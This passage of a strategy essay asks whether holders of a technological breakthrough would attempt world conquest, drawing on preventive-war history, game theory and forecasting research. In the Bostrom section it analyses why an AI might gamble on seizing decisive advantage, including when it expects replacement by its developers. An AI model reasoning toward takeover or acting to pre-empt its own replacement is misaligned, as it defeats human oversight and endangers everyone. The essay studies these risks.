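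These cases are typical of the survey. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it did its job. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the three trends that came close to measuring overall value after costs had a jump, though such trends are also the hardest to measure. Engineers can often greatly improve one feature by sacrificing the others. An army needs range, accuracy, numbers, supplies and trained crews at the same time, so a leap in one of these is of limited use until the rest catch up. Four of the ten events involved weapons or military aircraft: the Paris Gun, the converted bomber that first flew the Atlantic without stopping, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. Only the atomic bomb has prompted a serious argument that its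 owner could have conquered the world.

Some jumps were also foreseeable, which bears on whether rivals get time to respond. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903 but could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped in 1919 without a jump in aviation itself. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace points out that anyone watching both rockets and aircraft in the 1950s could have predicted the jump in how quickly a weapon could cross the Atlantic. A rival that tracks only the record would be surprised by such a jump, but it might see the jump coming years ahead if it also tracked the underlying technologies.

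The size of a jump can depend on the trend the researcher expects, much as a probability estimate depends on the choice of reference class. If ships were growing by a steady percentage each year, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if ships in general followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

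One finding favours those who predict sudden conquest. The speed of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material could carry electricity without resistance rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until 1987, when one material jumped 140 years ahead of the trend. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link between jumps and faster progress as a quick observation that needs checking. If the link holds, a rival that sees a leap should expect the leader to pull further away, and has less time to respond than the leap alone would suggest.

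The survey has little on production, the step that self-replicating machines are supposed to speed up. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, though the data are doubtful. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years, compared with every 104 years before. Both machines changed an industry, but neither clearly gave it a century of progress at once. However, neither machine could make copies of itself, so these cases lack the feature on which Drexler's prediction depends.

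## What a rational holder of a breakthrough would do

A technology can leap a century ahead of its trend, and its owner still has to decide whether to attack anyone. In 1997 Bostrom and Feynman both reasoned about that decision from costs and benefits, and came to opposite conclusions. Neither wrote the calculation out. A holder that wants the best expected result attacks if

pV − (1 − p)L − C > W.

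Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of winning, L is the loss from failing, C is the harm the war does to the holder whichever way it ends, and W is the value of keeping the lead in peace. The holder measures V, L, C and W on its own scale, so V can include safety or revenge as well as territory.

Suppose p is 0.6, V and L are both 100, and C is 10. Attacking is then worth 60 − 40 − 10 = 10. If peace with a lasting lead is worth 50, the holder leaves its rivals alone. If it expects them to catch up soon, so that W falls to 0, it attacks, although its weapon is no better than before. Solving the inequality for p gives the chance of success that the holder needs:

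p > (W + L + C) ÷ (V + L).

| What the holder expects if it waits | W | Chance of success it needs before attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Its lead lasts | 50 | 80% |
| A rival catches up and peace continues | 0 | 55% |
| A rival catches up and war becomes likely | −50 | 30% |

A frightened holder will therefore attack with a much weaker advantage than a secure one would need. Most predictions of sudden conquest focus on p, but the holder's expectations about peace can matter just as much.

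### Von Neumann, Russell and preventive war

John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it built up a nuclear arsenal. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He was sure a war would come anyway, and that it would be far worse once both sides had the bomb.

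In the terms of the inequality, he had a very low W. Suppose that peace is worth 50 if it lasts and −100 if it ends in a nuclear war with a rival that has caught up. If r is the chance of that later war,

W = 50(1 − r) − 100r = 50 − 150r.

An attack worth 10 beats waiting once r is above 40 ÷ 150, or about 27 per cent. Von Neumann's conclusion depended almost entirely on his claim that with the Russians it was not a question of whether but of when, which puts r at 1. W is then −100, and attacking makes sense even with a 5 per cent chance of success, because a failed attack is no worse than the disaster that waiting is certain to bring.

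The later war never happened. This is only weak evidence against him, because peace was 1.5 times as likely if the true risk was 10 per cent as if it was 40 per cent.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a more disputed case. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and should be ready to fight if it refused. In a letter of May 1948 he accepted that the Soviet army would overrun western Europe in such a war, but still thought it worth fighting. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war. In 1959 he told the BBC that he had in fact supported it and had forgotten. He said he had expected the Russians to give way, but "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". His defenders, such as the philosopher Ray Perkins, think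 he was recommending a threat and not an attack, but his critics find the letter hard to read that way.

A threat can be worth making even when an attack is not. Suppose attacking is worth 10, peace is worth 50, and having the rival give in without a war is worth 100. If a threat has an even chance of making the rival give in, a holder that really would attack after a refusal can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, slightly more than it gets from peace. But once the rival has refused, the holder would rather back down than fight, since peace is still worth more than the attack. A rival that understands this will refuse. Russell's plan therefore needed an American government that would fight after a refusal, even though it would have preferred to avoid war.

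### Why the United States held back

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common among American officers and officials around 1950, and not just among a few intellectuals. The title refers to the US nuclear advantage, which everyone expected to shrink.

The inequality predicts the timing of this interest fairly well. While the monopoly lasted, few people in government felt any urgency. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so W still looked high. The Soviet test in August 1949 changed that. A year later, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The commandant of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in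 a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned Matthews, and the air force suspended Anderson.

It explains the decision itself less clearly. NSC 68, a review of American strategy written in early 1950, considered a first strike and rejected it. The review argued that the blow would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The first two reasons correspond to a low p and a high C. The third is closer to a rule against such attacks whatever they might achieve.

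Trachtenberg also found that officials became more cautious in 1950 and 1951 because they thought the balance was moving against them, which a simple version of the theory would not predict. They believed that the United States was too weak to fight then, and wanted to avoid a confrontation until rearmament had taken effect. A state that expects its position to improve in two years and worsen in ten has a reason to wait two years. By 1953 the American position had improved, and President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the country to begin a war at the best time. His administration explicitly rejected preventive war in its formal policy at the end of 1954.

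The political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), asked why the United States did so little to preserve its monopoly by force or threats. He weighed practical obstacles, such as the small stockpile and the exposed position of western Europe, against Americans' reluctance to see their country start a war for that purpose. The effects of these reasons are hard to separate because they all favored restraint. The case would be more informative if the United States had been certain to win with few losses and had still held back. American restraint is good evidence of how a holder would act with a weapon that might not be decisive, but only weak evidence of how one would act with the overwhelming weapon that Drexler imagined.

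The government also had choices that the inequality leaves out. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international agency once an inspection system was working, provided that no country could veto punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. A holder can bargain, share, build up its forces or stay ahead, and W should be the value of the best of these options.

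### Bostrom on human organisations and AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to bring the world under a single authority. He thought a human organisation might hold back for several reasons that need not apply to an AI.

One reason the holder of a breakthrough might not attempt conquest is that people benefit less from additional resources the more they already have. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Suppose a state has a quarter of the world's resources and would lose them all if it tried to take the rest and failed. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, any chance of success above 25 per cent makes the gamble worthwhile. If it values them in proportion to the square root of the amount, its current share is worth √25 = 5 and the whole would be worth √100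 = 10, so it needs a chance above 50 per cent. Bostrom saw no reason why an AI's goals had to have diminishing returns of this kind.

A member of Katja Grace's reading group applied the point to the atomic bomb. He thought the United States would probably have turned down a gamble with even odds of global dominance or destruction. An AI might accept it, he thought, if it was indifferent to risk, followed no moral rules and wanted the resources of the wider universe.

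People also follow rules that forbid some actions regardless of the result, settle for outcomes that are good enough, or act as they think a president or a general should. They know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned, which makes them wary of an unprecedented and irreversible step. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to see the consequences more clearly and so hesitate less.

Conspirators have to fear one another too. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, Bostrom asked, what would stop 35 of the 60 from then excluding the remaining 25? Each member has to consider whether they would be excluded later. An AI whose parts share one set of goals would not have this problem.

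Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have been appallingly destructive. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm everyone else at the press of a button, without hurting anybody. L and C in the inequality then fall to zero and p is close to 1, so a holder would attack even if it valued peace highly.

These claims describe what an AI could be like, but an AI might also be cautious, or its developers might succeed in training it to refuse. Its situation matters as well as its goals. A system that expects its developers to replace it next year has little to gain by waiting, like a state that is about to lose its lead.

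Fearon doubts that anyone could have Bostrom's button. In his paper for Perry World House and RAND, he notes that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, size and strength could decide a war between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. If he is right, AI could make its owner much richer and better armed without lowering L very much. He considers a planned first strike unlikely, even if AI makes one more likely to succeed, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

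### The rivals' decision

Rivals may attack first if they expect the holder to become unbeatable, so the holder has to allow for that.

Fearon's earlier paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives a general account of why rational states fight. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer to agree in advance on roughly what the war would have decided. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger has a 0.6 probability of winning, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to the stronger and 0.3 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

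Something has to prevent that bargain. The states may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff, or they may not trust each other to keep the agreement. Fearon, and later Robert Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed how a shift in power creates this lack of trust. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can hold it to the promise.

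A simplified version with two periods shows how large the shift has to be. In each period the two states divide something worth 1, and a war in the first period gives the winner everything in both. The declining state would win a war now with probability p₁ and later with probability p₂, and a war costs it c at either time. Fighting now is worth 2p₁ − c. If it keeps the peace, the most that its rival can offer today is the whole of the first prize, and in the second period the rival need offer only what war would then bring. That adds up to 1 + p₂ − c. The declining state therefore attacks if

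p₁ − p₂ > 1 − p₁.

A state attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than its present chance of losing. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning today can accept a fall of up to 40 points, while one with a 90 per cent chance will fight to avoid a fall of more than 10. This weakens predictions of restraint, because the holder of a breakthrough has a high chance of winning now and usually expects rivals to copy the technology. Slow shifts in power are less dangerous, since the states can adjust the bargain a little at a time.

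In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI as capable as people at most tasks. They thought a preventive war was unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop someone else from getting it.

These models depend on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war because it was desperate about its future if it stayed at peace. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for stability than how close it really is. A country behind in the race might not be desperate. China, for example, could let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results, and expect to put them to better use.

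### Wars that begin because people expect them

Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, warned that such beliefs can bring about what they predict. He was responding to Yudkowsky's scenario of uploads with a lead of a day or less, and to a suggestion by Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, that a state with such a lead could disarm the world's dictatorships. Hanson wrote that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". If each side thinks the other wants complete victory, neither can safely share or trade.

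By the earlier formula for W, a holder with an attack worth 10 strikes if it thinks the risk of being attacked later is above 27 per cent. A rival in a similar position makes the same calculation. With the same weapons, both wait if they put the risk at 10 per cent, and both prepare to strike if they put it at 40 per cent. In either case, each side's behaviour confirms what the other expected.

Hanson admitted that a group which suddenly got cheap uploads and believed itself in a total war might devote everything to military dominance. But he saw nothing about uploads that made this more likely than with any other big invention, and most winners in a system of property and peace do little harm with their gains. He noted that an uncertain new technology gives hope to whoever is behind and alarms whoever is ahead. He thought governments had wasted a great deal of money on races they imagined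 they had to win.

A reader objected that a holder with an overwhelming but temporary advantage might reasonably choose total war whatever anyone else believed. In the inequality, this means that p is high and W is falling for technical reasons. Hanson's warning applies best to intermediate cases, where an attack would tempt only a holder who is already afraid. These cases cover a large range, so people who write about these scenarios have some responsibility for how frightened governments become.

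### Deterrence by sabotage, and riding out the race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using rivals' fear as a deterrent rather than calming it. It called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this in advance, so none would try.

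Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends on what the rival thinks sabotage would prevent. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of working, and the rival would lose 20 to retaliation either way. If the rival expects the leader to conquer it, a loss of 100, sabotage lowers its expected loss from 100 to 70 (50 + 20). If it expects only to become relatively poorer, a loss of 10, sabotage raises its expected loss from 10 to 25 (5 + 20), so it does better to do nothing. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works only among governments that already take sudden conquest seriously.

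*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's project on the geopolitics of AI, objects on practical grounds that a threat to attack a great power's computing centres is hard to believe, that intelligence about rival projects is poor, and that nobody has defined the point at which an attack should come. The essay recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, since none would let a rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They want to make that impulse more stable.

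Mueller's analysis supports parts of both positions. A state that is losing the race might willingly accept retaliation in kind if the leader would lose more in the exchange, so the leader would have to threaten something worse. But an attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear any threat. Cyberattacks and quiet sabotage are much easier to hide than missiles, though the attacks that are easiest to hide may also achieve the least.

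*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends instead that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, regardless of which country is ahead. The idea comes from the Cold War, when developments in strategy helped to stabilise the rivalry between the superpowers. In the inequality, such measures lower an attacker's p and raise the defender's W, because a country that can survive coming second has less reason to strike first. The strategy requires defences to improve as fast as attacks do, which nobody can guarantee against a breakthrough of unknown size.

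### Holders who disclosed an advantage

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI are a recent example of holders who chose not to exploit a breakthrough. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects information on the internet. They told the American government promptly and consulted it about what to make public. They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

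This choice is easy to explain as self-interest. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, and they pointed out that laboratories outside America were doing research too, so neither could count on a long lead. They use the same internet as everyone else, so they were also exposed. A company also has to consider its customers and the law, and it could do little with other people's secrets that would be worth losing those customers.

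A government has more to gain from keeping such a discovery secret than a company does. Britain read much of Germany's coded traffic in the Second World War and kept the fact secret until the 1970s. An intelligence service that found such a weakness today might well say nothing, and nobody outside would know. Announced discoveries are therefore a biased sample of how holders behave. The two companies also warned one government earlier and in more detail than the rest of the world. In this case the government used the warning to urge a faster move to the new standards, which makes the discovery less useful to anyone who wants to exploit it.

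### How well such reasoning predicts real decisions

Strategists still use these methods. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. A model like this can be consistent and still wrongly predict what governments do. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested how well game theorists predict decisions in real conflicts.

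He asked because managers at a New Zealand electricity company had role-played how its competitors would behave in a new market, then ignored the result because it was so different from what they expected. They next tried game theory, which one of them said was no help at all. The market later developed as it had in the role-play.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave people written descriptions of six real conflicts, with the names disguised, and asked them to predict the decision from a short list. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, using whatever methods they liked. Other participants made 207 forecasts by unaided judgement. In a further 158 cases, participants role-played the dispute, and their group's decision served as the forecast. The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, unaided judgement 28 per cent and role-play 64 per cent.

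Critics suggested that other conflicts might suit game theory better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore kept the five earlier conflicts in which the parties had dealt with each other and added three more, of the types that game theorists had chosen for their own published predictions.

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Students' role-play |
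|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists protest over public funding | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants supermarkets to sell its appliances | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers at a steel company disagree about an investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
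| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over water in 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The 23 game theorists did no better than students who guessed what would happen, and did worse than chance in four of the eight conflicts. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those with more experience. Before seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected game theorists to be right 50 per cent of the time and role-players 40 per cent.

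Green's collaborator J. Scott Armstrong argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that biases in the design of the 2002 experiment had favoured game theory, so even its small gain over unaided judgement might be illusory. Armstrong had worked on role-playing for years and was not a neutral judge, but Green's later results were consistent with his view.

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and most were about pay or business. In the only one that resembles a decision about war, six of the game theorists' eight forecasts were right. That dispute ended without war after Saudi Arabia mediated and Syria let more water through. Anyone who assumed that most crises end peacefully would have predicted this outcome without game theory.

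The experiments, which tested experts working from a page or two of description, suggest that the inequality's weak point is its inputs. They do not show that the inequality itself is wrong. A forecaster has to estimate what the parties want and what they would refuse, and role-players may discover this by arguing with one another. According to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, Green and Armstrong found in 2011 that merely imagining oneself in the other side's position did not improve accuracy. Yet most people do this when they estimate V, L and W for a government twenty years from now. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts were also less accurate when they were confident, getting 28 per cent of those forecasts right and 41 per cent of the others.

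RAND now runs exercises about AI that borrow from role-play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an imagined crisis. All the participants are on the American side. Green's experiments also had people playing the opponents, and the interaction between the sides may be why the forecasts were better.

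### What the calculation still needs from history

Past cases were more useful in these tests when experts used them systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list earlier conflicts like the one described, rate the similarity of each, and say which decision its outcome implied. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. In the same eight conflicts, 46 per cent of these forecasts were right, compared with 32 per cent when experts used unaided judgement. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time.

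According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, 41 experts made 60 forecasts with the method while working alone, and 96 without it. The 60 per cent figure therefore comes from a small group of people who had lived through something similar, whereas nobody has yet held a decisive strategic advantage. Still, experts improved when they had to compare cases, which counts somewhat against replacing precedent with reasoning about rational actors.

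Most of the terms in the inequality have to be estimated from past cases. Estimates of p and C rest on how weapons and armies have performed and how populations have responded to bombing, as the Harmon committee's estimates did. Estimates of V depend on how much conquerors have managed to extract and how many people they needed to keep order. Estimates of W depend on how long leads have lasted and how often states with a fading advantage have used it.

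Attacks on nuclear programmes come closest to a record of that last kind. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China in 1969, but neither country went ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The states that were bombed did not yet have a nuclear weapon, while China was a vast country that could have fought a long war. This is roughly what the inequality predicts when L and C are the terms that differ.

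The historical record is also a reason to lower the estimate of V. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that after Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in the 1981 raid, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. The raid had given Iraq a stronger motive and taught it to hide its work, so the victory was worth less than it first appeared. A leader planning to use a breakthrough once, to end all competition for good, would need some reason to expect a more lasting result.

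Researchers can study decades of such decisions by governments. An AI system that made the choice itself would have no comparable history, so its developers would have to infer its V and W from tests in which nothing real was at stake.
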